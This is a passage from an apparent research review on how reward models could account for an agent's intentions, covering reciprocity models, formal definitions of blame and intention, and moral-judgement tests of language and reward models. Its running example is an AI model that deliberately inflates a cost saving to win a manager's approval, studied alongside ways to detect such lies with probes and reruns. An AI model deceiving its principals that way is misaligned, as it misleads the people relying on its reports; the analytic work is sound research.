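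Fan and colleagues report 89.1% agreement between pairs of annotators. To correct for agreement by chance, they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their value of 0.767 indicates good agreement and implies that the annotators would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance. On the harder tasks, though, they could use official solutions and labels from three language models as help. They don't seem to have simply copied the models' labels, which matched the final ones only 67% to 72% of the time.

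Lightman and colleagues similarly showed labellers the correct final answer. This helps people notice mistakes, but it also tells them whether the attempt succeeded. In mathematics that may do little harm. When labellers judge an agent's decisions, knowing that the episode failed could make them rate reasonable steps lower, just as participants in Baron and Hershey's study rated a physician's decision lower when the patient died.

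Raters can agree on most steps and still often disagree about mistakes, because most steps in a successful attempt are plainly fine. For Uesato and colleagues' model trained on final answers, at least one rater found a mistake in 31.7% of the solutions that reached the right answer, but both did in only 7.9%. When one rater found a mistake, the other agreed only about a quarter of the time, even though these were primary-school problems.

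Researchers disagree about how hard it is to collect reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues think it adds little work beyond asking annotators to organise their reasons as a list of specific points, but Wang, Wang and colleagues consider good human critiques expensive and hard to obtain.

None of these studies measured agreement about what an agent knew or intended. Agreement would probably be lower than for steps, because labellers have to infer both, and the Knobe effect suggests that their answers would partly depend on the outcome.

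How developers handle disagreement among annotators would then matter a great deal. Fan and colleagues' annotators discussed each disputed step until they agreed. For their creative-writing test, Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people label each of 350 examples and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. Applying that rule to judgements of conduct would remove many of the cases where people weigh luck and intention differently.

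## Representing intention as an input to the reward

A label such as "meant to mislead" records a labeller's conclusion about intention, but not the facts behind it. Economists and computer scientists have tried to define intention in terms of an agent's options, its beliefs and how much it values each result. A reward function could take these as inputs if someone can measure them.

### Kindness as a payoff difference times an intention factor

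Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, proposed a formula for how a player in an economic game judges what another player did:

kindness = intention factor × (my payoff − the other player's payoff)

The intention factor is 1 if the other player had a reasonable alternative. Otherwise it is ε, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the judge minds an unequal result that nobody chose. A judge with ε = 0 cares about inequality only if someone intended it, while a judge with ε = 1 ignores intentions.

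In the ultimatum game, the 8/2 offer gives the responder a payoff difference of 2 − 8 = −6. If the proposer could have offered 5/5, the intention factor is 1 and the kindness is −6. If the only alternative was 10/0, the proposer couldn't have been more generous, so the factor is ε. With ε = 0.2, the kindness is −1.2.

Kindness then affects what the responder wants:

utility = my payoff + ρ × kindness × change in the other player's payoff

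Here ρ measures how strongly the responder cares about returning kindness or unkindness. When kindness is negative, lowering the other player's payoff raises the responder's utility, so rejecting the offer can be worth the payoff the responder gives up. If payoffs are measured as shares of the total, the predicted chance of accepting an 8/2 offer is 5 / (12 × ρ × intention factor), capped at 1.

With ρ ≈ 0.74 and ε ≈ 0.62, the formula matches the acceptance rates from the 2003 experiment for the alternatives 5/5 (56%) and 10/0 (91%). This is a weak test, because two free parameters can usually fit two numbers. The other two games are more informative.

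When a kinder offer would have left the proposer behind, Falk and Fischbacher reduce the intention factor, since people don't expect others to put themselves at a disadvantage:

intention factor = max(1 − proposer's shortfall under the alternative / responder's shortfall under the actual offer, ε)

For an alternative of 2/8, this gives 1 − 6/6 = 0, so the factor is again ε. The factor is also ε if the proposer had no choice. The theory therefore predicts 91% acceptance in both games, but the actual rates were 73% and 82%.

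Falk and Fischbacher found a similar gap in a questionnaire in which 111 students rated the kindness of offers on a scale from −100 to 100.

| What the proposer could offer | Average rating of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 8/2 or something less generous | −9.1 |
| Only 8/2 | −31.5 |
| 8/2 or 2/8 | −47.7 |
| 8/2, 5/5 or 2/8 | −70.6 |
| Any split of 10 in whole numbers | −71.9 |

The intention factor is ε in the first three rows, yet the ratings differ a lot. Students seem to have given the proposer some credit for passing up a greedier offer, which the formula doesn't allow for.

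### Why the reward needs beliefs

Rabin (1993) and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) define kindness without comparing the two players' payoffs. They compare what a player gave with what that player could have given. Hinz and Nicklisch (2015), in *Reciprocity Models Revisited*, set out the Dufwenberg–Kirchsteiger version for simple games:

reference value = (highest payoff the other player could have given me + lowest) / 2

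kindness = payoff the other player gave me − reference value

The reference value excludes options that are worse for both players whatever happens next. When the alternative to 8/2 is 5/5, the reference value is 3.5 and the kindness is −1.5. When the alternative is 10/0, the reference value is 1 and the kindness is +1, so the same offer counts as kind. With no alternative, the kindness is 0.

In longer games, what one player gives another depends on what the other does next. Suppose Ann can either end a game with 4 points for herself and 1 for Ben, or let Ben choose whether they get 5 each or he gets 8 and she gets none. If she expects him to share, letting him choose gives him 5 points, so the reference value is 3 and her kindness is 2. If she expects him to take everything, letting him choose gives him 8, so the reference value is 4.5 and her kindness is 3.5.

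Ann does the same thing in both cases, and Ben may respond in the same way, but her expectation differs. A reward function that depends on kindness therefore needs Ann's beliefs as an input, as well as the situation, her action and her options. Ben can't observe her beliefs, so he has to judge her by what he thinks she expected. Labellers are in the same position when they judge an AI system.

Falk and Fischbacher also use expected payoffs, and their choice set contains the payoffs that the judge thinks the other player saw as possible. In the purchase example, an intention factor based on the actual options is the same for the honest mistake in B and the lie in C, since both assistants could have written an accurate report. A factor based on the options as each assistant saw them can differ, because the assistant in B thought it was choosing the accurate report.

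### A test with twelve games

Hinz and Nicklisch tested both theories in an online experiment with 427 responders and 69 proposers. They included the 8/2 offer in every game and varied the alternatives.

| Alternatives to 8/2 | Intention factor | Kindness relative to the reference value | Rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ε | 0 | 35% |
| 9/1 | ε | +0.5 | 32% |
| 3/7 | 1/3, or ε if higher | −2.5 | 48% |
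| 3/4 | 5/6, or ε if higher | −1.0 | 49% |
| 4/3 | 1 | −0.5 | 54% |
| 7/3 | 1 | −0.5 | 55% |
| 5/5 | 1 | −1.5 | 57% |
| 10/0, 9/1, 6/4 | 1 | 0 | 48% |
| 10/0, 9/1, 5/5 | 1 | −0.5 | 50% |
| 9/1, 7/3, 6/4 | 1 | −0.5 | 59% |
| 9/1, 7/3, 5/5 | 1 | −1.0 | 61% |
| 7/3, 6/4, 5/5 | 1 | −1.5 | 62% |

The intention factor predicted rejections fairly well in the games with one alternative or none. Rejections were rarest when the factor was ε and most common when it was 1. It also predicted different rejection rates for 3/7 and 3/4, but the rates were almost the same, even among people who accepted 8/2 when there was no alternative.

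The reference value did worse. It implies that nobody would reject 8/2 when the alternative is 9/1, since the offer is then kind, but about a third of responders rejected it. It also implies that rejections would be most common when the alternative is 3/7.

The intention factor is always 1 when there are three alternatives, because a single better option is enough to make the offer fully intentional. Rejection rates nevertheless ranged from 48% to 62%. They were lowest in the two games where 8/2 was the second most generous of the four offers, and higher where it was third or last. When the only alternative was 5/5, 57% rejected 8/2. Adding 10/0 and 9/1 to the options lowered the rejection rate to 50%.

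Responders made 34 decisions each, and the researchers paid only a tenth of the pairs, so people may have rejected offers more freely than they would with more money at stake. This could explain the high overall rejection rates, but not the differences between games. Hinz and Nicklisch suggest combining the theories, so that responders judge the intention behind an offer against the whole set of options and its severity by the inequality it produces.

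A yes-or-no input to a reward model, such as "a better option existed", would therefore lose information that people use. Using the full set of options would keep that information, but someone has to decide which options belong in the set. An assistant that lists its own alternatives could make a mediocre choice look better by adding terrible ones.

### Degrees of blame

Economic games come with a list of options and payoffs. To handle other situations, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use causal models, which describe how each variable depends on others and so what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They first define how blameworthy an action a is for a bad result, compared with an alternative a′:

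difference = max(0, P(bad result after a) − P(bad result after a′))

blame = difference × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. The larger the number N, the less cost excuses the agent. An agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative. In one example, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If someone pulls it, five still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. When cost has no effect, an agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five.

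In purchase C, the assistant wrote the inflated figure, which was certain to give the manager a wrong figure, when it could have written the true one. If honesty had no extra cost, the assistant's blameworthiness is 1. In B, the relevant alternative is checking the figure again. Suppose a single reading leads to a wrong figure 5% of the time, a second check cuts this to 1%, and checking costs 1 unit with N = 10. The assistant's blameworthiness for not checking is then (0.05 − 0.01) × 9/10 = 0.036.

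These numbers depend on whose probabilities the formula uses, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that they shouldn't always be the agent's own. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may think a drug is safe because he didn't read the warnings. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have had. By that standard, if the spreadsheet carried a warning that half its readers get the figure wrong on a first look, the assistant's blameworthiness in B would rise to (0.50 − 0.01) × 9/10 ≈ 0.44.

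The formula covers negligence but leaves out intention. Someone who diverts a trolley to save five people can be fully blameworthy for the one death this causes without having intended it. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions, however, an agent gets no praise for a good result it didn't intend. People may be less strict, since they tend to reduce blame for uncontrolled harm more than they reduce praise for uncontrolled help.

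### Would the agent have acted otherwise?

Several researchers define intention by asking what the agent would have done if its action made no difference to the result. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) makes such comparisons using influence diagrams, which are graphs of an agent's decisions, their effects and the value of those effects. It uses the inferred intentions to explain how people judge trolley problems.

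Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a version that applies to machine learning systems. An agent intended a result of its action a if some alternative a′ would have been just as good for it, had a′ been guaranteed to bring about the same result:

expected utility of a ≤ expected utility of a′ with the result fixed as it would be after a

The utilities and probabilities are the agent's own. An agent can have several reasons that are sufficient only together, so the definition allows a set of results. The set must be the smallest one that satisfies the condition, which excludes irrelevant side effects.

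In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he wouldn't start the fire, so he intended to get it. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Ward and colleagues designed their definition to fix a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, which can count lucky events as intended. Suppose a video app's algorithm earns a reward whenever a user keeps watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm can intend for the user to fall asleep even though it has no influence over whether that happens. Ward and colleagues' definition requires the agent to believe that its decision affects the outcome.

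Another difficulty is deciding which alternatives to compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and counts the effort of a rescue as a loss of 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he saves George.

He intended to save George if his choice is compared only with doing nothing. If it is compared with saving two people, he also intended to protect his shoes, because the double rescue would be worth 19 if his shoes were safe. Someone has to decide whether the second comparison matters, which is partly a moral judgement.

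### The definition applied to the two false reports

To apply Ward and colleagues' definition to purchases B and C, suppose the true saving is $40,000 and both assistants write $60,000. In B, the assistant wants the manager to have an accurate belief, which is worth 1 to it. In C, the assistant wants her to approve the purchase, which is also worth 1. It expects her to approve with probability 0.9 if she believes the saving is $60,000 and 0.5 if she believes it is $40,000. The result to test is how, in the assistant's view, the manager's belief compares with the true saving.

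| Step | B: honest mistake | C: lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What does the assistant think the saving is? | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| 2. What belief does it expect the report to produce? | An accurate one | One that is too high |
| 3. How much does it expect to gain by writing $60,000? | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4. How much would it expect to gain by writing $40,000? | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5. How much would it expect to gain by writing $40,000 if the belief in step 2 were guaranteed? | 1 | 0.9 |
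| 6. What belief did it intend? | An accurate one | One that is too high |

In both cases, the guarantee makes the alternative as good as the actual report, so the assistant intended the belief it expected to produce. Only the assistant in C intended to inflate the manager's belief. The definition counts means as well as ends, so this holds even though that assistant cared about the belief only because it led to approval.

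The two columns already differ at step 1. The calculation can't begin without information about what the assistant believed the figure was. The assistant's goal also matters. If it knew the true figure but wrote $60,000 because round numbers were easier to format, it would have foreseen the false belief without intending it, just as Bob foresaw the damage to the car.

This could make the definition a poor match for human judgement. In Cushman's welding stories, expecting harm affected ratings of wrongness more than wanting it did. A reward function that penalised only intended harm would penalise Bob too little, so it needs a separate input for what the agent foresaw.

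### Four ways to estimate intention

Inverse planning works backwards from actions to aims. It assumes that an agent chooses sensibly given what it believes and wants, then applies Bayes' rule:

P(aim | action) ∝ P(action | aim) × P(aim)

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) lists earlier studies that used this approach to infer people's beliefs and desires, the costs they weigh, and how much they value others' welfare.

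Suppose honest assistants mistakenly overstate a saving in 4% of reports, dishonest assistants overstate one in 90%, and 1% of assistants are dishonest. After one overstated report, the probability that the assistant is dishonest is about 19%. It rises to 84% after a second and 99% after a third. If 10% of assistants were dishonest, the probability after the first report would be 71%. A judgement based on a single episode therefore depends largely on what the observer assumed beforehand.

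More episodes help distinguish lies from honest mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. An assistant that always misreads the same column would soon appear to be lying. The same movement can also serve different aims. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) point out that someone whose raised hand hits a person may have meant to hit her or only to answer a question.

A second method is to rerun the situation with one fact changed. Ward and colleagues use this for a behavioural version of their definition of intention, which doesn't require knowledge of the agent's beliefs or goals. If the agent acts differently when a result is guaranteed, that counts as evidence that it intended the result.

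They apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the agent should collect a coin. During ordinary training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When other researchers placed it directly in front of an agent trained this way, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, and kept dropping them if the user said "apple" instead.

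In the purchase example, developers could tell the assistant that the company has already approved the purchase. An assistant that lied to get approval would no longer have a reason to lie, while one that misread the spreadsheet would probably misread it again. But the liar might still write the false figure, since the choice of figure no longer matters to it. Ward and colleagues rule this out in their proof that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree, by assuming that the agent departs from its alternative only for a strict gain. Developers could also make the spreadsheet clearer, which should correct the honest mistake but not the lie.

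A language model's answers can change with small differences in wording, so one changed answer in a rerun is weak evidence. Reruns, like rollouts, may be infeasible for long tasks.

Changing one fact can also change more than the researchers intended. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user mentioned already knowing how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with the explosive until the user named it, in which case it didn't intend to teach the user. Or naming the explosive may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case GPT-4 may still have intended to teach the user.

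Developers can also ask the system for its reasons or read the reasoning it writes before acting. In a variant of the banana test, GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on once the user had. Its behaviour matched its stated plan, but the researchers had instructed it to reason towards that goal. Stated reasons are less reliable when an agent has something to hide. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that stated reasons can also get worse when training rewards only correct choices.

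The last approach is to measure the system's internal states. Developers can train a classifier, often called a probe, to predict from a neural network's internal activity what the network treats as true. If a probe indicated $40,000 while the assistant wrote $60,000, this would suggest a lie.

However, the spreadsheet is part of the assistant's input in both B and C, so the assistant's internal activity may contain the true figure even when it has misread which figure is the saving. The probe would have to identify the figure the assistant relied on, and developers would need training examples in which they already knew which figure that was. Even if the probe read the assistant's belief perfectly, it would not show what the assistant was trying to do.

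Each method provides a check on the others. A stated reason is more credible if the behaviour changes in reruns as the reason implies, and a probe is more credible if altering the activity it measures changes the report. Agreement is weaker evidence when the estimates share a source, such as a probe trained on the system's own explanations. Agreement is also less reliable if the system earns reward for changing the estimates.

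### Do AI systems have intentions?

Some researchers avoid attributing intentions to AI systems. Ward and colleagues cite Shanahan (2022), who warned against describing language models with words like "believes" and "intends". They also cite Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023), who defined lying by language models without referring to intention because the concept had no clear definition for such systems. Carroll and colleagues (2023) wrote only that a manipulative system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive".

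Ward and colleagues reply that their behavioural definition makes such claims precise and testable. They prove that it coincides with the subjective definition for agents that make the best possible choice after every relevant change to their environment and meet the condition about strict gains. They think GPT-4 comes close enough for the definition to be useful, but accept that it is unclear how far language models work this way.

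The behavioural definition is so broad that a thermostat would count as intending to warm the room, because it turns off the heating once the room is warm. Ward and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the term more appropriate the more a system behaves like a rational agent. Someone who thinks intention requires understanding or consciousness won't accept this, because no amount of adaptive behaviour would show that a system has either.

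Developers can collect useful data without settling whether AI systems have intentions. If AI systems do have intentions, a reward model needs estimates of what the system believed and wanted, and of how uncertain those estimates are. If systems only behave as though they have intentions, the reward model needs data on how their behaviour changes when the incentives or the available facts change. Reruns that vary these conditions are relevant in both cases. An assistant that inflates figures only when it needs approval has a different policy from one that misreads confusing spreadsheets, whether or not people describe the difference as one of intention.

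Labellers may also disagree about whether a machine has intentions. Developers could treat this disagreement as noise, or ask labellers what they assumed and include the answer as an input to the reward model.

If intentions are internal states, two systems could behave identically in every possible rerun even though one was honest and the other deceptive. A reward model given only their behaviour would wrongly give them the same score. If intentions are only patterns of behaviour, the same score would be correct.

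## Tests of whether language models and reward models weigh intention

Developers would need fewer extra inputs if existing models could infer intention from an ordinary record and weigh it as people do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that a reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score instead of text. It may therefore inherit some of the language model's ability to recognise motives.

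A reward model built from a language model that can weigh intention may make no use of that ability. The language model could rate a lie as worse than an honest mistake when asked, while the reward model gives the higher score to whichever report is better written. The two therefore need separate tests. Researchers have often asked language models for moral judgements, but rarely about cases that differ only in intention. They have tested general-purpose reward models on moral questions much less. The closest work to training a reward model on judgements about intention is a driving experiment with two raters.

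### Means, side effects and avoidable harm

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, gave language models 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers. They also asked 25 people per story whether the act was permissible. Experts marked five features of each story, including whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent used physical force. The weight of a feature is a simple difference:

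effect of a feature = share of "yes" answers in stories with it − share in stories without it

For a language model, the probability of answering "yes" takes the place of the share.

People found harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means, but no model showed a clear preference. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people in disfavouring physical force. People were also more accepting of an act that saved the agent's own life, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 favoured acts that benefited others.

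GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9% of the 62 moral stories, the best result of any model tested. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", and people were divided on 29 of the stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%. GPT-4 did better on stories where people mostly agreed, ranking a permissible act above an impermissible one about 74% of the time.

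Nie and colleagues checked GPT-4's explanations for 20 stories on which it disagreed with people and found none that misstated the facts, so misreading doesn't seem to explain the differences.

In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 50 scenarios from templates, each in eight versions. In one scenario, an architect can renovate a park, which will temporarily deprive residents of it. The versions differ in whether this harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would happen anyway, and whether the architect causes it or fails to prevent it.

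In a test of ten scenarios with mild harm, 100 participants rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Avoidability changed permissibility ratings more, by 0.24 points compared with 0.09 for whether the harm was a means or a side effect.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern, unlike the models of 2023, but their ratings of intention and permissibility were less closely related than people's. The versions in which harm was a means contained the words "As a means to", so the models may have responded to the phrase instead of working out the agent's plan. GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing harm as a means from harm as a side effect when it wrote the stories, so the researchers had to generate the two kinds separately.

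More recent models still react strongly to how harm comes about. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) had ten small and medium-sized models choose actions in 90 dilemmas. Nine put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm when given no instructions about priorities.

The researchers counted a refusal to answer as a choice not to intervene. In the trolley dilemma that involves a push, for example, a refusal counted as not pushing, so a model that often refused would look like one that objects to direct harm.

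Singh and colleagues also gave the models lists of priorities to follow. Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.99 when the list began with a ban on direct harm, and between 0.72 and 0.93 when it covered only minimizing harm to humans, then animals, then robots. They conclude that models handle prohibitions better than comparisons of harm. But they say that scores for different lists aren't comparable, so the difference in scores is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it appears.

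The dilemmas in CORDA state what each action will do, so they include no accidents and, unlike Cushman's welding stories, don't separate what an agent believed from what happened.

### What models call intentional

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested models for the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more often when it is bad. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring about its effect on them. The model rates from 0 to 10 how intentionally he caused the deaths. The researchers used 40 stories with bad side effects and 40 with good ones, and measured:

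Knobe effect = average rating for bad side effects − average rating for good ones

Llama, Mistral and Gemma models were compared before and after fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions and fit human preferences. Before fine-tuning, the models' ratings of how intentional good and bad effects were largely overlapped. Afterwards, all three models rated bad effects as more intentional.

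Fine-tuning may have taught the models this human asymmetry. But a model without fine-tuning may be poor at answering a question with a number, which could hide an asymmetry that was already there. Fine-tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so the result doesn't show that preference data caused the asymmetry.

The researchers removed the effect by replacing a fine-tuned model's internal activity at one critical layer with activity from its earlier version. They conclude that a specific set of layers contains the bias. However, the activity at a layer includes the results of the layers before it, so the replacement changes more than that layer's contribution.

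If developers used such a model to label whether an assistant had acted on purpose, its labels would depend partly on whether the result was good, as human labels do.

Models may also differ from people in the motives they attribute to others. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services nobody provided. The physician keeps quiet, reports it inside the clinic, reports it to the authorities, or tells the press. The models rated four possible motives on a six-point scale, and Wu and Shi compared these ratings with those of participants in earlier studies.

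The ten models tested were Gemma 4 12B, four recent Claude models and five older models. When the physician reported the fraud, all ten rated him as more concerned for others, less self-interested and less eager to harm his colleague than people did.

Wu and Shi tested whether Gemma's internal activity registered bad motives that its ratings didn't reflect. They trained probes of that activity on short texts that state why someone acted, then put the probe readings and Gemma's ratings on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. The last two columns of the table are for a report inside the clinic.

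| Motive | Gemma's rating compared with people's, across the three kinds of report | Probe reading | Gemma's rating on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.87 to 1.16 points higher | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Duty | 0.08 lower to 1.36 higher | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Self-interest | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings roughly matched the probe readings for the two selfish or hostile motives, so there was no sign that it represented these motives more strongly than its ratings indicated. Its ratings for the two good motives were well above the probe readings, so they may not reliably reflect what Gemma represents internally about someone's good intentions.

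Wu and Shi also had Gemma explain in its own words why an insurance employee had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers, depending on what the employee did, and in at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, such a motive appeared in 55% to 93% of Gemma's answers.

This suggests that a model used as a judge may miss a bad motive when the record contains only hints of it, but take account of one that is plain from the record. A judge that starts with a low estimate of malice needs more evidence before it treats a false figure as a lie. The study doesn't show that people judge motives better, because a fictional physician has no true motive to check against. Gemma's ratings also weren't equally generous to everyone. Whistleblowers are fairly sympathetic figures,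 and when the physician kept quiet, Gemma rated even his good motives lower than people did.

### Facts stated and facts implied

Psychologists usually state outright in their stories what the agent wanted and what happened. Records of an AI system's work often leave these facts implicit, and models can respond differently when they have to infer a fact.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule for a good cause, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. They rewrote 269 of these dilemmas to spell out the benefit, for example with "to prevent greater loss of life", while trying to keep the consequences the same. Other versions described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with family members.

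Most of the 22 models became about 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule, and spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, spelling out the benefit had the smallest effect, at 8.3 points, compared with 10.5 for vivid suffering and 12.2 for family members. If labelling shows a similar pattern, an assistant could win a model's approval for a questionable act by describing its benefits more explicitly, even when the description adds no new information.

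The survey also showed that agreement with people's verdicts doesn't imply agreement about what should change them. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, matched people's original verdicts on only 35% of the dilemmas, while GPT-4o mini matched 65%. But OpenHermes's reactions to two of the three changes were closer to people's than GPT-4o mini's were. With only 20 dilemmas, these comparisons are rough.

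*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) studied a different kind of hidden fact. The researchers gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas and either stated a person's gender and race or made the model work them out from a logic puzzle. In the main analysis of 13 models, decisions that went against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points with the hardest puzzles. The models usually solved these puzzles, and the increase remained when the researchers counted only correct solutions.

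The study is about fairness between groups, so applying it to intention is a guess. But a model might similarly penalise an assistant when the record includes the words "it knew the figure was false", and penalise it less when the model has to infer this by combining two log entries. A test that only states intentions outright would not detect this difference.

Language models used as judges also have a weakness that resembles outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists "fallacy oversight" among their biases, which means ignoring errors in the steps of an argument and looking only at whether the final result is correct. Blaming someone for bad luck is a different error, but it also gives the result too much weight.

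None of these experiments compared an accident with a failed attempt to do harm, or a lucky agent with an unlucky one who made the same choice. Those comparisons would most directly test whether a language model weighs intention and outcome as people do.

### General-purpose reward models

A reward model can't explain its judgement, so researchers give it two texts and see which gets the higher score. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models this way, including some that produce an implicit reward, and analysed five leading reward models in detail. The tests used two collections of moral examples, Moral Stories and ETHICS. The table shows the range of accuracy across the five models. Guessing would give 50%.

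| Source of the pairs | What the reward model had to prefer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | An action that follows a social norm, with its consequence | 88.0–95.1% |
| ETHICS: virtue | A character trait that fits the described behaviour | 92.9–97.7% |
| ETHICS: deontology | A reasonable excuse over an unreasonable one | 86.1–94.4% |
| ETHICS: justice | A reasonable statement over an unreasonable one | 83.5–90.5% |
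| ETHICS: common sense | An acceptable action over an unacceptable one | 48.3–72.1% |
| ETHICS: utilitarianism | A more pleasant situation over a less pleasant one | 42.1–56.1% |

The low scores in the last two rows are weak evidence about the models' ethical judgement. In the utilitarian test, the prompt was a question about whether "the following situation" was pleasant, and the reward model scored the situation as if it were the answer. When the researchers instead requested a description of a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard examples rose to between 69.3% and 78.7%. In the common-sense test, about half of the pairs joined unrelated texts. On properly matched pairs, one model, INF-ORM-70B, scored 39.4% with the original prompt and 99.6% with a clearer one.

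These changes illustrate that a reward model scores how well a text answers a prompt. In the virtue test, for example, one item describes someone who vacuums the living room every hour, and the correct trait is "obsessed", not "selfish". Choosing the right word requires some understanding of character, but it doesn't require rating obsessive behaviour above selfish behaviour.

Moral Stories comes closer to describing an agent's conduct, and it includes a statement of intention. In one story, Jerry is late for work, can't find his toothbrush and wants to brush his teeth. In the approved version, he buys a new toothbrush, gets to work on time and receives a compliment. In the other, he uses his partner's toothbrush, and she ends the relationship and throws him out.

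Jerry's intention is the same in both versions, while his action and its consequence change together. Suppose a reward model simply adds up points for the intention, the action and the consequence. The difference in its scores is then:

r(approved) − r(other) = (difference in points for the action) + (difference in points for the consequence)

The points for the intention cancel out, so a reward model that gave intention a lot of weight would get the same result as one that gave it none. A model that preferred happy endings and ignored Jerry's conduct would also choose correctly in this story.

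Two changes would make the collection more useful. Researchers could separate conduct from results by swapping the consequences, so that buying a toothbrush ends badly and using the partner's ends well. They could also change only the intention, so that Jerry uses his partner's toothbrush to clean his teeth in one version and to annoy his partner in the other.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that models with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, also tended to do better on Moral Stories and ETHICS. They then averaged the correlations with RewardBench across these two tests and a safety test, the three that had correct answers. Among the 13 models built specifically as reward models, the average correlation was weaker and no longer significant. A high place on a general leaderboard is therefore limited evidence of moral judgement, and none of these results isolates the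 effect of intention.

### A driving experiment with two raters

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on people's ethical preferences about unavoidable collisions. They wrote 200 emergency scenarios in which a self-driving car can stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. For each pair of responses, raters chose the more ethically appropriate one, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the raters' choices. They then trained a driving policy on a reward that weighted the learned score at 70% and built-in safety rules at 30%.

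On the test set, the policy trained with human preferences chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of emergencies. A policy trained without those preferences reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. The first policy sacrificed the car's occupants in about half of the scenarios, even when this didn't minimise casualties, and the researchers conclude from this that raters rewarded perceived heroism.

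The two raters came from a general college population and had never formally studied Kantian or utilitarian ethics. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that the result reflects this pair's preferences and may not hold for others.

The explanation is uncertain even for these two raters. The fitted reward model's inputs are the chosen action and 40 numbers about the situation, such as speeds and counts of passengers and pedestrians. None of these inputs describes what the car was trying to do. The paper also doesn't report asking the raters for their reasons, so "heroism" is an interpretation of their choices.

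The policy also never swerved left, although doing so would have caused the fewest casualties in half of the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't by itself explain why it would swerve right but not left. Another possible cause is overfitting to noise in the preferences, which is how the researchers interpret the training curves. The learned reward levelled off while the policy's performance on casualties kept getting worse. Such overfitting fits poorly with their claim that the model faithfully learned what the raters wanted.

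The two accuracy figures may not be comparable. The first corresponds to 17 of the 40 test scenarios, but the second, 90.3%, does not correspond to any whole number of them. In any case, the second policy's training reward was designed to favour the actions that the test counts as correct.

The experiment still illustrates the difference between learning a moral theory and learning people's judgements. A reward model can score low on minimising casualties and still have learned its raters' judgements, if the raters cared about something else. To check whether it has, the researchers would have to test it on the raters' own judgements of new cases, and vary intention while keeping the casualties the same.

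### An experiment with matched pairs

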